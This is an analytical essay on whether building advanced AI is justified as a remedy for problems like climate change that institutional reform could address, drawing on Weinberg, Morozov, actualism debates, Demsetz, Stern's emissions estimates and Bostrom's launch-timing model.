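# Arguments for developing AI as a remedy for problems that better institutions could solve

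## The argument that AI is needed because institutions fail

Many people who defend building ever more capable artificial intelligence (AI) argue that it would solve grave problems that governments, markets and treaties are not solving. They make this argument about disease, hunger, war and bad government. Climate change is a convenient first case because it has attracted serious proposals for both institutional reform and AI. Some people want a carbon tax or an emissions treaty with penalties, while others expect AI to find cheaper clean energy and cut waste.

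Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, favors developing AI over constraining it to meet climate goals. In 2024 an interviewer asked him whether the world could meet AI's demand for electricity and still keep to those goals. He replied with the words ITPro used as a headline, *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway*, and explained that "we're not organized to do it". He said he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it and having the problem." The goals he doubted included the Biden administration's target of net-zero emissions by 2050, according to Computing's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals*. In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, Gary Marcus objected that Schmidt has a large stake in companies that build AI, and asked whether the technology is worth enough to society to justify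 the bet.

One could also accept Schmidt's whole diagnosis and draw the opposite conclusion, that if the problem is a lack of organisation, perhaps we should organise ourselves better.

### Institutions, reform and advanced AI

An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and procedures through which people act or decide together, such as a court, a market, a treaty or a health service. Reform means any improvement to institutions or to how they make decisions, such as a new tax, a quicker drug regulator or a different voting rule. In this debate, reform is the alternative to AI, though the two are not entirely separate, since AI might help a ministry do its work and a better-run ministry might pay for useful AI.

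Advanced AI means systems that match or exceed skilled people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence means systems that far exceed them. A program that forecasts the load on a power grid is neither, and developing one doesn't require a sweeping justification.

Institutions often fail because of a collective action problem, in which each party does best by acting in a way that leaves all of them worse off. In a hypothetical example, ten countries must each choose whether to cut emissions. A country that cuts loses 3 units, and every country, including that one, gains 1 unit from the cut. Whatever the other nine do, a country is therefore 2 units better off if it does nothing. So all ten do nothing and end with 0, when each would have ended with 10 − 3 = 7 if all had cut.

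There are two possible solutions. The countries could reform their institutions by setting up a body that fines any country that does not cut. A fine of more than 2 would make cutting the better choice for each country, provided the body had the power to collect it. Alternatively, somebody could invent a process that brings the cost of a cut below 1, and each country would then cut for its own gain without a treaty. People hope AI will produce this sort of invention, but that depends on such a process existing.

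### Weinberg's question

The hope that engineers could solve social problems without having to change people is older than computers. *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (Johnston, 2018) traces it to Howard Scott, the spokesman of an American movement called Technocracy Inc., who liked to tell a story about streetcars. In his story, passengers rode on crowded running boards and fell off. Laws, policing and public education did little to prevent this, but the problem went away when engineers built cars without outside platforms.

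The lasting version of this argument comes from Alvin Weinberg's *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966). Weinberg was a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which had grown out of the wartime atomic bomb project. By "social engineering" he meant the legal, moral, educational and organisational devices by which a society gets people to behave differently. He argued that social problems exist because many individuals behave in ways that harm the whole, so solving them requires persuading many people to change, often against their immediate interest. He thought technical problems involved far fewer decisions. In his view, mobilising the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy. He therefore asked how far we could get round social problems "by reducing them to technological problems".

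A technological fix, in his sense, is a use of technology to resolve a social problem with little or no change in social behaviour. His main examples were large ones:

- Poverty. Marxists had wanted to redistribute goods. Mass production made so many goods that, in Weinberg's view, there was more than enough to go round even under an unfair distribution.
- War. The hydrogen bomb made large-scale war irrational for leaders who were no kinder than their predecessors.
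- Population growth. The pill demands motivation every day, whereas an intra-uterine device demands it once.
- Water. Californians could go on watering their lawns if nuclear reactors desalinated the sea.

He estimated that for $4 billion a year the United States could build enough desalting capacity to feed more than ten million additional people each year, and he had "little doubt" that huge plants would be built on dry coasts within ten to twenty years. He also mentioned Ralph Nader's point that safer cars would cut traffic deaths sooner than better drivers would, and the idea of giving free air conditioning to every Black family in Watts, the Los Angeles district, on the theory that riots tend to happen in hot weather. In print he called the air conditioning idea "really fanciful", but according to Johnston he also lobbied for it in Washington, along with a wall between North and South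 Vietnam.

Weinberg's definition covers fixes that eliminate a problem and fixes that only alter it so that people can resolve it more easily. His critics tend to skip the second kind, which helps reform instead of replacing it. If an invention lowers the cost of a cut for the ten countries from 3 units to 1.5, each country still loses half a unit by cutting, so the invention alone doesn't solve the problem. But a fine of just over half a unit would now be enough to make cutting worthwhile, where it used to take a fine of more than 2, and a weak treaty might manage the smaller fine.

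He was also franker about the weaknesses than his reputation suggests. Technological solutions, he wrote, tend to be "incomplete and metastable, to replace one social problem with another", and the peace of the hydrogen bomb was his own best example. The often-quoted charge that fixes are "at best temporary expedients" appears in his article as the complaint of the social engineers. Byron Newberry's encyclopedia entry *Technological Fix* presents it as Weinberg's own view, which is a slip in attribution but hardly an injustice, because Weinberg goes on to say that the social engineers are right and that technology "will never replace social engineering". What it does, he argued, is widen the reformer's options and buy time. (He could be bolder elsewhere. Johnston reports that he was circumspect before social scientists and optimistic before engineering graduates.)

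Weinberg's claim about buying time applies to AI in principle, but another part of his case applies poorly. He preferred reactors and desalting plants partly because "their feasibility is relatively easy to assess" once one understands the science, and he asked for fixes "within the grasp" of the technology of his day. Using advanced AI to cure climate change would mean building a machine that then has to find the fix, and nobody can estimate the cost of that as Weinberg did for desalted water.

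### Solutionism

By the 2010s the enthusiasm had moved from federal laboratories to Silicon Valley. In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013; excerpted in *Policy Options*), the writer Evgeny Morozov criticized it as "solutionism", the ideology behind recasting complex social situations as "neatly defined problems with definite, computable solutions". He took the word from architecture and planning. *Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow*, a paper on the Dutch contact-tracing app, credits the urban designer Michael Dobbins with coining it, although the political scientist Samuel Huntington had used it in 1957.

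Morozov's objection was that the makers of these gadgets decide what the problem is before anyone has looked into it, not that the gadgets fail. In online education, for example, a company that sees teaching as the delivery of information can have five random classmates grade an essay and average the marks, and it will produce graduates cheaply. But if education is training in how to think, the company has solved a different problem. He also worried that cheap and immediate results can drain support from slower, more demanding reforms. In Schüll's interview with him, *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, he objected to regulating citizens through apps at the expense of regulating industries through laws. He also admitted that he locked his phone and internet cable in a safe with a timer so that he could write, and conceded that this could be called a privatised technical solution. Technology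 Liberation Front's *People are smarter than they look* (2013) granted that technologists like to solve things that are not really problems, but said Morozov overestimated the effect on society.

The word soon became an insult, which made the concept hard to use in argument. In *Technological Remedies for Social Problems*, Sætra and Selinger (2024) propose definitions meant to be neutral. They define a techno-fix as "a technological remedy for a social problem" that makes only "minimal use of political power or economic incentives" to change an individual's behaviour and "does not require changing social norms". They define solutionism as "a way of thinking about social problems" marked by "confidence in human reason" and in our capacity to find and carry out many strategies for overcoming obstacles and seizing opportunities, typically by courses of action that "significantly alter social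 norms". Techno-solutionism, in their definition, is "a technology-driven approach to solutionism" that is "rooted in Promethean optimism about the revolutionary potential of science and engineering".

They separate the remedy from the outlook, and they also divide remedies by whether social norms have to change. They class electric cars and carbon capture as fixes. They class radical geoengineering as techno-solutionist, along with proposals to replace human institutions and decision-making with computational systems. AI can fall into either category. If it designs a better battery, which people buy because it is better, the result is a techno-fix. If a government hands economic policy to it, the result is not a techno-fix, and it lacks the main advantage Weinberg claimed for such fixes, that they don't have to wait for people to change their minds, because a great many people would have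 to change theirs first.

Their neutral vocabulary has not displaced the older one. In ordinary use, "solutionism" is still a criticism of the habit of treating social problems as technical ones before asking what kind of problem they are. One example is the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology", which Pérez-Urbina (2025) uses as an epigraph in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*. Pérez-Urbina coded 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025, sentence by sentence, for signs of excessive trust in technology over other remedies. Such talk generally increased after the launch of ChatGPT, but the executives held a broad range of views. The corpus is small and the paper describes its scores as heuristics, but the findings are still a good reason not to treat "Silicon Valley" as having a single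 view.

### The remedy argument in standard form

According to the remedy argument, we should build advanced AI because it would solve a grave problem that existing institutions are not solving. When applied to a particular problem, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Problem: the problem does grave harm.
2. Failure: existing institutions will not end the harm in time.
3. Efficacy: advanced AI would end it.
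4. Comparison: no alternative, reform included, does as well all told.
5. Conclusion: therefore we should build advanced AI.

Strictly speaking, the argument also needs a principle that connects means to duties, something like "where a harm is grave, take the best means of ending it". Few people will dispute the principle when it is stated this loosely. The words "all told" in the Comparison premise matter more, because they include all the expense, harm and risk of building AI. An AI that cured malaria and then caused a worse catastrophe would satisfy Efficacy but fail Comparison.

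Failure concerns institutions as they are, while Comparison also includes institutions as people might reform them. Schmidt's remark blurs the two. His claim that we are "not organized" to meet the climate goals supports Failure, but it doesn't show whether organising ourselves would be harder, slower or riskier than building advanced AI. He compares betting on AI only with constraining it, not with reforming climate policy. His word "bet" is also weaker than the "would" in Efficacy, and probably more accurate.

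The "should" in the conclusion can mean three things, and they need different amounts of support.

Building AI may be permissible, meaning that nobody does wrong by building it. The Comparison premise hardly matters to this claim. A town may build a bridge even if a ferry would serve as well, provided it does not expose people to dangers it has no right to impose on them. Someone who argues only that building AI is permissible must therefore address the risks to others, but can leave aside the merits of reform.

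Building AI may be advisable, meaning that it is the wisest course open to us. This claim depends entirely on the Comparison premise, since AI has to be better than reform after we count the drawbacks and dangers of both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's analogy with risky surgery for a fatal condition is an argument of this kind.

The argument may instead claim that building AI is required, so that we would do wrong to refrain. This claim holds only if the alternatives are inadequate. A small advantage for AI isn't enough, because people are often free to choose a slightly worse remedy that they understand better. Sam Altman of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has come close to making this claim. *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (Morozov, 2023) quotes him as saying that artificial general intelligence, another name for advanced AI, is "probably necessary for humanity to survive"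 because "our problems seem too big" to solve without better tools. Evidence that AI speeds up research in some field may help to show that building more of it is permitted, or even wise, but it falls far short of showing that humanity cannot survive otherwise.

### Three arguments that resemble it

People also defend AI on the grounds that it is profitable, that it is worth having for its own sake, or that rivals will build it anyway. The remedy argument differs from these because it would lapse if a treaty ended climate change and other reforms solved every other problem on the list.

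The argument from profit would remain, because investors would want their returns as much as before. Morozov argues that companies that have taken billions from investors must earn the money back, and that public bodies that come to depend on their services may face steep price rises. This is a reason to doubt that the AI companies' products will match what AI's defenders describe, and to check those defenders' claims with care, as Marcus suggests in Schmidt's case. But a defender who stands to profit from AI may still be right about it.

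Someone who values AI for its own sake, as an intellectual achievement or a new kind of mind, would also be unmoved by the treaty, as would someone who thinks a rival will build AI regardless. The rivalry argument has official backing in the United States, where AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes two successive administrations as supporting American firms in a race. That argument can hold even if AI does no good. Defenders often move among these arguments in a single speech, and may switch to competition with China when the remedy argument falters on climate.

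### What the critics attack

Refuting the remedy argument requires finding a premise that is false for the problem at hand, and showing that someone is a solutionist does not do this. Solutionism is a bad habit of thought, but it can lead to a true conclusion, just as a doctor who prescribes antibiotics for everything will be right about some infections. The argument can also come from a person without the habit, who has studied a problem closely, worked for years on reforming the relevant agency, and given up. Sætra and Selinger propose a neutral concept of techno-solutionism, and say that anyone who wants to denounce a techno-solutionist owes further analysis. They add that critics who treat every fix as a fallacy infer from past failures that future fixes are certain to fail. Hight and Norbisrath (2021), in *The social nature of technology fixes*, likewise hold that worries about fixes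 are often misguided, because the concept is value neutral.

Critics usually attack the Efficacy premise. They still make much the same complaints that Weinberg recorded, that technological fixes treat symptoms, wear off and create new problems. Newberry's explanation is that technologies work best on specific, well-defined problems that don't change, while crime, poverty and public health are broad, ill-defined and always changing. This is persuasive for bridges and software, but it is less clear whether it holds for advanced AI, because defenders of AI expect it to handle the ill-defined work that earlier machines could not do. Morozov's older criticism targets the Problem premise instead, because he doubts that the harm has been correctly described. His criticism works well against online courses but less well against cancer, where the patient and the engineer agree on what is wrong.

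Critics pay much less attention to Failure, perhaps because they believe it too. Morozov accepts that climate change and obesity demand immediate action, and he doesn't think governments have handled either well. The critical literature on Comparison is thin. Instead of pursuing advanced AI, Morozov proposes more scholarships and public libraries, and a "Manhattan Project for culture and education". These may well be better uses of the money, but he doesn't say what they would cost, when they would happen or who would vote for them.

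The sociologist Amitai Etzioni saw this weakness in 1968. Newberry describes his example of brighter street lamps, which critics dismissed by saying that crime would merely move elsewhere. Etzioni replied that no one knew where the criminals went, only that the original symptom had been reduced. He added that society's choice is often "between treatment of symptoms and no treatment at all". If he is right about a given problem, AI only has to do better than whatever will happen if nobody enacts a reform, which is much easier than doing better than the best reform anyone can describe.

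## What it means to say that better institutions could solve a problem

Critics of AI tend to say that better institutions could solve a problem, and defenders tend to reply that they won't. Both can be right. For example, a town council may be able to repaint a rusting bridge this summer but certain not to do it, because none of its members cares about the bridge.

The Failure premise, that existing institutions will not end the harm in time, is a prediction, like the one about the council. It is easy to mistake it for a claim about what institutions can do, which makes the remedy argument seem stronger than it is.

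### Could, would if they tried, and will

Political philosophers long used the word "feasible" without saying much about what it meant. Silva (2019) gives Gilabert and Lawford-Smith much of the credit for changing this. In *Political Feasibility* (2012), they called a state of affairs feasible, roughly, if it is "one we could actually bring about".

They offered two tests of feasibility. Under the binary test, an outcome is feasible for somebody only if bringing it about does not conflict with a hard constraint, such as a law of logic or physics. A treaty to abolish the greenhouse effect would fail this test, but a treaty to tax carbon would pass, as would almost every reform that anyone has seriously proposed. The scalar test ranks the remaining outcomes by how likely the people concerned would be to bring them about if they tried, given the soft constraints they face. Soft constraints are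 economic, institutional and cultural obstacles that make an outcome harder to reach but that people can change.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that governments will make a serious attempt at a climate treaty with penalties, and a 60 percent chance that they will succeed if they do. The chance that the treaty will work is then 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 percent. If governments are instead 60 percent likely to try and only 10 percent likely to succeed, the chance is still 6 percent, so the Failure premise looks equally good in both cases. But if governments would probably succeed and don't want to try, campaigners should persuade them to try. If governments keep trying and failing, somebody should design a better treaty or look outside politics, perhaps to AI. We can't tell which of these situations we are in just from a long record of missed climate targets.

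The political philosopher David Estlund has argued that we should not count unwillingness as inability. On his account, a person is able to do something if they would tend to succeed when they tried and didn't give up. A lecturer could easily dance like a chicken in the middle of a lecture. They almost certainly won't, but it would be odd to call the dance infeasible. Estlund concludes that people can't escape a requirement of justice by pointing out that they are too selfish to meet it.

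The ten countries in the earlier example would all gain if all of them cut their emissions, but no single country can bring that about. So "could solve this" is true of the ten as a group but not of any one of them. "Try" is ambiguous in the same way, since a treaty that would succeed if every government tried may have no chance if only three do.

### Professor Procrastinate

In *Oughts, options, and actualism*, Jackson and Pargetter (1986) discussed what someone should do if they could act well but know that they won't. Philosophers still argue about their case, a variant of one that Holly Smith devised in 1978.

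In the version of the story that Baker tells in *Knowing Yourself*, an editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a friend's new book. He is the best person for the job, because the friend is "a clear thinker but a murky writer" and Procrastinate would bring out things in the book that other reviewers would miss. But he knows that if he accepts, he will keep putting the work off and never finish, and the book will get no review, which is the worst outcome. If he declines, someone else will write a passable review. Nothing prevents him from writing the review himself, since he "suffers from a vice, not a compulsion", as Baker puts it.

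We can score the outcomes, say 10 for a review by Procrastinate, 6 for a review by someone else and 0 for no review.

Actualists say that he ought to decline, since declining leads to 6 and accepting leads to 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) defines actualism as the view that an agent ought to do something if they can do it and doing it would lead to a better outcome than doing anything else would. Possibilists say that he ought to accept, since they hold that an agent ought to do something if they can do it and it belongs to the best series of acts they can perform over the rest of their life. The best series, worth 10, is to accept and then write the review, and he can't write it without accepting first.

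The two camps agree about the facts, including that Procrastinate can write the review. They disagree about whether his future laziness should count in deciding what he ought to do now. The case also works if we are uncertain whether he would finish. If he has a chance p of finishing, accepting is worth 10p on average, and an actualist who goes by averages will tell him to accept only if p is above 0.6.

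Each view has consequences that are hard to accept. The possibilist must say that Procrastinate ought to accept the review, however terrible the results would be if he didn't write it. Possibilists usually reply that he has an unconditional duty to accept and write the review, and a conditional duty to decline, given that he won't write it. This reply is sensible, but it concedes most of what matters in practice to the actualist.

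Actualism seems to excuse people too easily. Baker describes Sarah, who is in the control room of a power plant during an emergency. She could save everyone by holding down a lever, but there is a spider on it. She is free to hold on despite her fear of spiders, but she would let go and run. If she presses an alarm button instead, half the people in the plant will survive. An actualist must tell her to press the button. Baker finds it incredible that she could justify letting half her co-workers die by saying that she would otherwise have let them all die.

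Jackson and Pargetter were actualists, but they tried to keep something of both answers by making "ought" relative to a set of options. Procrastinate ought to decline if the options are just accepting and declining, but he ought to accept and write if they are the longer courses of action open to him. He can't do both, but he can avoid doing wrong by accepting and writing, because then it would no longer be true that he would fail to write, and the reason for declining would disappear. Baker thinks ordinary moral judgments don't work this way and that common-sense morality is inconsistent about such cases. He traces the trouble to the question of whether an agent's own will is part of the situation the agent has to deal with, as other people's characters undisputedly are.

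### Whose failure it is

Suppose a society can either commit to reform and leave advanced AI unbuilt, or build advanced AI and leave its institutions as they are. Suppose also that reform would be best if carried through, AI would be an adequate second, and giving up AI for a reform that never happens would be worst. This ranking is generous to AI, since it leaves out the possibility that the AI itself does the most damage. The society is in Procrastinate's position. If it won't carry the reform through, an actualist will tell it to build the AI, and a possibilist will tell it to reform.

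Nothing outside the society prevents the reform. When its members say "we won't reform, so we have to build AI", they are treating their own future choices as if they had no control over them. An actualist can accept the inference and still blame them for needing it, while a possibilist will not accept it.

The engineers at a single laboratory can't pass a carbon tax, so the best series of acts open to them doesn't include passing one, and actualists and possibilists have no reason to disagree about this case. The laboratory may take the legislature's inaction as given, to the extent that it can't influence it. Large companies lobby, so they can't treat all of climate policy as given.

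The laboratory's managers, however, will choose whether to use their systems to work on batteries or advertising, whether to sell them to oil companies, and how much testing to skip when a competitor gets ahead. If they defend their work by saying that AI *could* stop climate change, while insisting that reform *won't* happen, they are judging themselves by what they could do, as possibilists would, and everyone else by what they expect them to do, as actualists would. A consistent actualist would also ask what the laboratory will do with the AI.

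A government has to plan around other governments' refusal to sign a treaty, but its own refusal is a choice, and it would be odd to cite that refusal as a reason for building AI.

An economist who is sure that a parliament will never tax carbon may be right to recommend subsidies for AI research instead, but the parliament may still have a duty to tax carbon. The philosopher Douglas Portmore, quoted on the blog Philosophy, et cetera (2009), similarly argues that the fact that we ought to advise Procrastinate to decline does not show that he ought to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, goes further and says that an adviser may have to give false advice, as with a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. False advice may be fine with a child, but in public life the people who could carry out the reform hear it too.

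A serious objection to claims about what a society ought to do is that humanity, unlike Procrastinate, has no single mind and no institution through which it can decide anything. This lack of organisation is exactly what people complain about. The objection seems right about humanity as a whole, where "we could" means only that enough people could act well if they somehow acted together. It is weaker when applied to a parliament, which has members, votes and a procedure for passing laws, so a parliament that could tax carbon but doesn't is much like Procrastinate.

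It matters who "we" are when Schmidt says that "we're not organized" to meet the climate goals. The remark may be sound as a forecast for investors, but if the public or its representatives said it, they would be closer to admitting their own failure.

### The nirvana fallacy

Economists have a related dispute about whether to judge arrangements by how they could work or by how they do. In *Information and Efficiency*, Demsetz (1969) replied to Kenneth Arrow's argument that free markets would spend too little on invention. He accused economists of taking a "nirvana approach", in which the choice is "between an ideal norm and an existing 'imperfect' institutional arrangement". They find that the real arrangement falls short of the ideal and conclude that it is inefficient. His alternative, the comparative institution approach, was to compare real arrangements with one another and choose the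 one likely to come closest to the ideal. The ideal can still serve as a standard, provided every arrangement is measured against it.

He thought the nirvana approach encouraged three mistakes. People assume that the alternative has none of the faults of the present arrangement ("the grass is always greener"). They forget that removing a fault requires giving something up ("the free lunch"). And they blame an arrangement for not working as well as it would if its members were less selfish or less cautious ("people could be different").

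Demsetz mostly used this argument against people who wanted more government. Econlib's *Harold Demsetz* mentions his complaint that the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, kept new airlines out of the market. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) makes the general point that self-interested legislators must pass a new policy and self-interested regulators must then run it. Critics of AI are open to the same charge when they compare the data centres that companies are actually building with a global carbon price that every government adopts and no one evades.

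Defenders of AI make this mistake at least as often, and with less excuse, because nobody has ever seen what they describe. They imagine that the AI does what its makers intended, that the makers intended something good, and that every utility and household adopts what it invents. They then compare this with the United Nations climate talks as they are. The claim that people could be different applies to AI companies as much as to voters. A fair comparison would be between the AI that actual companies will build and sell, under the laws we are likely to have, and the reforms that actual parliaments might pass.

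But Demsetz's method works best where several arrangements already exist and we can compare how each has done. Neither an untried reform nor advanced AI has a record, so comparing them requires honest forecasts of both. Nor is every untried reform a nirvana. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, was also untried when it was proposed.

### Climate change as a test

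Schmidt acknowledged that AI was not clean. Business Insider reports that he spoke of "the enormous needs of this new technology" and said "we're not going to get there through conservation". According to ITPro, he expected large power bills to push firms towards efficiency. So he is betting that AI will save more emissions than it adds.

*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful published attempt to check this. Nicholas Stern is an economist at the London School of Economics, and some of his co-authors work at Systemiq, a consultancy. They estimate that AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions in three sectors by a total of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2035. Earlier estimates came from Microsoft with PwC (1 to 2.5 billion tonnes a year by 2030) and from Google with BCG (2.6 to 5.3 billion). Stern and colleagues note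 that those studies were not peer reviewed and that companies selling AI took part in them.

| Sector | Saving in 2035 (billion tonnes a year) | What AI does | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.8 | Forecasts supply and demand and manages the grid, so that solar and wind plants deliver up to 20% more of their capacity | Grid operators take up the tools |
| Meat and dairy | 0.9–3.0 | Finds proteins that taste better and, at the high end, cost no more than meat | Substitutes reach 18–50% of the market instead of about 8–14% |
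| Cars and other light vehicles | 0.5–0.6 | Organises shared travel, finds cheaper batteries and places chargers | More people share vehicles, and electric car adoption rises by 25–28 percentage points |

The saving is between 12 and 20 percent of the 27.2 billion tonnes these three sectors emitted in 2023. It would close about a third of the gap between the projected emissions path without AI and an ambitious one.

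The estimates for meat and cars depend on how people choose to eat and travel. The whole estimate also depends heavily on judgment. To predict adoption, the researchers rated each technology's affordability, attractiveness and accessibility on a five-colour scale from dark red to dark green. They decided how far AI would improve these ratings by 2035, then read market shares off curves fitted to older technologies. The method is reasonable, but a change of one colour can change the estimate by a great many tonnes. Nearly all of the spread between 3.2 and 5.4 comes from meat substitutes. The power estimate is given without a range, although the 20 percent behind it is a maximum. The underlying data are not public.

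Stern and colleagues estimate that data centres will add 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes of emissions a year by 2035. They multiplied AI's electricity use in three growth scenarios by the emissions of an average grid under three levels of climate policy. The estimate includes electricity for every use of AI, and most uses have nothing to do with the climate. It may be too high because it doesn't account for the renewable power that data centres buy. Even if data centres add the full 1.6 billion tonnes, AI would need to deliver only half of the low estimate of savings to offset them.

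Electricity demand is growing fast. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a McKinsey projection that data centres worldwide will need 171 to 219 gigawatts by 2030, against about 60 in 2023, with AI taking around 70 percent of the capacity. It also reports that Google's emissions were 51 percent higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite efficiency gains and more renewable power. The report is a catalogue of risks and acknowledges that it may seem pessimistic, but its Google figure was measured, unlike the projected savings.

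Both sides of the account leave out the rebound effect, the tendency to use more of something once it becomes cheaper or more efficient. Stern and colleagues state that they did not count it, nor any use of AI in high-emission activities such as drilling for oil. This seems to be a common gap. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) report in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that over 80 percent of studies describe AI's effect on the environment as positive, and that most look at particular applications and neglect economy-wide effects. If AI halves the emissions from each unit of output but output grows to two and a half times its original level, total emissions rise by a quarter.

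O'Neill and colleagues give no estimate in tonnes. They write as advocates of post-growth economics, which rejects growth as a goal for rich countries, and many economists are more hopeful about separating growth from emissions. But their worry becomes more serious as AI becomes more capable, because the people who expect the most from advanced AI also expect the fastest growth. A binding cap on emissions would contain the rebound, and they recommend caps on resource use, but adopting any such cap would be an institutional reform.

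The estimates depend on policy in other ways too. Stern and colleagues measure their savings from a baseline that draws on governments' announced climate pledges. Schmidt expects governments to miss their goals, so he can't use the figure without adjusting it. If he is right, the grid would be dirtier, so each extra unit of wind power would avoid more emissions, but each data centre would cause more and AI would have fewer wind farms to manage. LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually* makes the reduction conditional on AI being "effectively applied", and the World Economic Forum's *What is AI's role in the climate transition* (2025) says that market forces alone are "unlikely to drive AI's application toward climate action". Stern and colleagues want an "active state" that funds research, steers AI towards public goods and regulates data centres.

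A state that can do all this is better organised than the one Schmidt described. It might still be unable to tax carbon, because voters generally mind subsidies less than taxes. Some governments may well pay for better grid software but never pass a carbon tax, and for them the bet on AI is reasonable. But Stern and colleagues estimated what AI can do "in its current format and applications". Their figures support using the AI we have to run power grids and look for better batteries, but don't show how much more we would gain by building advanced AI.

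## How to weigh building AI against reforming institutions

The Comparison premise is that no alternative to AI does as well overall. To test it, we need a common measure for an AI that might cure ageing or kill everyone and a reform that might add a few years to most people's lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) measures the case for AI in years of life expectancy. He mostly leaves out reform, but his model is simple enough that we can add it.

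### Surgery or roulette

Some opponents of superintelligence compare building it to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks the comparison is misleading, because refusing to build superintelligence would not keep us safe the way refusing to play roulette would. About 170,000 people die every day, and on present trends nearly everyone now alive will be dead within decades.

He prefers to compare us with a patient who has severe heart disease. Without a bypass operation the patient might live for several more months, though the small risk of dying each day would add up. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds the patient gains many healthy years. Whether to operate, and when, depends on how the patient feels about risk, how much better life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to turn up.

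Bostrom takes a person-affecting stance, which here means that he counts only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves for future work an analysis from an impersonal stance, which would also count people who may be born later. He also sets aside considerations he calls arcane, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds.

### The 97 percent threshold

His simplest model offers two choices, to launch superintelligence now or never to launch it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a successful launch would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the risk that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

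(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

He also states this in terms of hazard rates, meaning the chance of dying in a given year. Let m₀ be the hazard before the launch and m₁ the hazard after a successful one, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life before and after. Launching then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

With a constant hazard, life expectancy is one divided by the hazard, so m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. If life after the launch is no better than life now, the threshold is again 97 percent. If it is twice as good, the threshold rises to 98.6 percent. Bostrom also considers a modest case in which AI never solves ageing but raises life expectancy from 40 years to 60. The threshold is then 33 percent, or 67 percent if life is also twice as good.

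Bostrom claims that, on these assumptions, launching at any risk of annihilation below 97 percent would raise average life expectancy. He does not recommend launching at a risk that high, and he adds that his whole analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Patients can postpone surgery, and Bostrom's later models allow us to postpone the launch while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk is 50 percent today and safety work removes a tenth of whatever risk remains each year. Waiting for the first year takes about 5 percentage points off the risk. It also exposes each person to a 2.5 percent chance of dying before the launch, but half of those people would have died in the launch anyway, so the real cost is about half that. Waiting is worth it at first. As the risk shrinks, each further year removes less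 of it, and the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where r is the rate of safety progress, equal to −ln(1 − g) if safety work removes a fraction g of the risk each year. In this example that happens after 9.4 years, at a risk of about 19 percent.

Very slow or very fast progress in safety work favours an earlier launch. If safety work removes only 1 percent of the risk a year, waiting achieves so little that it is best to launch at once, even if the risk is 50 percent. If it removes 90 percent a year, waiting 1.7 years is enough.

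The answers depend on how much we care about the distant future. Bostrom tries discounting, or counting a year of life for less the further away it is. A discount rate of 3 percent a year lengthens the 9.4-year wait to 11.3 years. Discounting makes a much larger difference if safety work makes no progress. With a fixed risk of 50 percent, it changes the best choice from launching at once to never launching. If life after the launch would be twice as good, launching at once is best again, even with discounting. Allowing for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives generally lengthens the wait, but rarely by much.

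His most elaborate models divide the wait into a period before AI reaches human level and a pause between that point and full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, because researchers will then have the real system to study. In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, human-level AI arrives in five years, the initial risk is 50 percent, and the best pause is 1.3 years. If we could also choose when human-level AI arrives, it would be best to have it immediately and still pause for 1.3 years, which would put full deployment 3.7 years before human-level AI would otherwise have arrived. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that AI should reach human level quickly and then move more slowly to full deployment.

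He assumes both the burst of safety progress and its rates, which are 70 percent a year for the first few months, 25 percent for the next year, and much less after that. Assuming a burst is reasonable, since engineers usually learn more from a machine than from a theory of it. But if the burst turns out to be small, there is less reason to hurry to build the AI.

### Adding reform to the model

A real heart patient would also hear about drugs and diet. Bostrom's choice between launching now and never launching includes no such alternatives, so the calculations below extend his model and do not appear in his paper.

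Suppose, generously, that reforms to health services, drug regulation and public safety would add 10 years to the average remaining life of people now alive. Without AI, people could then expect to live another 50 years on average, instead of 40.

| What successful AI would give | Highest acceptable risk without reform | Highest acceptable risk if reform adds 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 96% |
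| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 39% |
| 60 years | 33% | 17% |

Without discounting, reform lowers the threshold by the years it adds divided by the years AI would give. A reform that added 10 years would lower it by less than 1 percentage point if AI would give 1,400 years, but by nearly 17 points if AI would give 60. A reform that added 20 years would lower the threshold in the modest case to zero, so no risk of annihilation would be worth taking.

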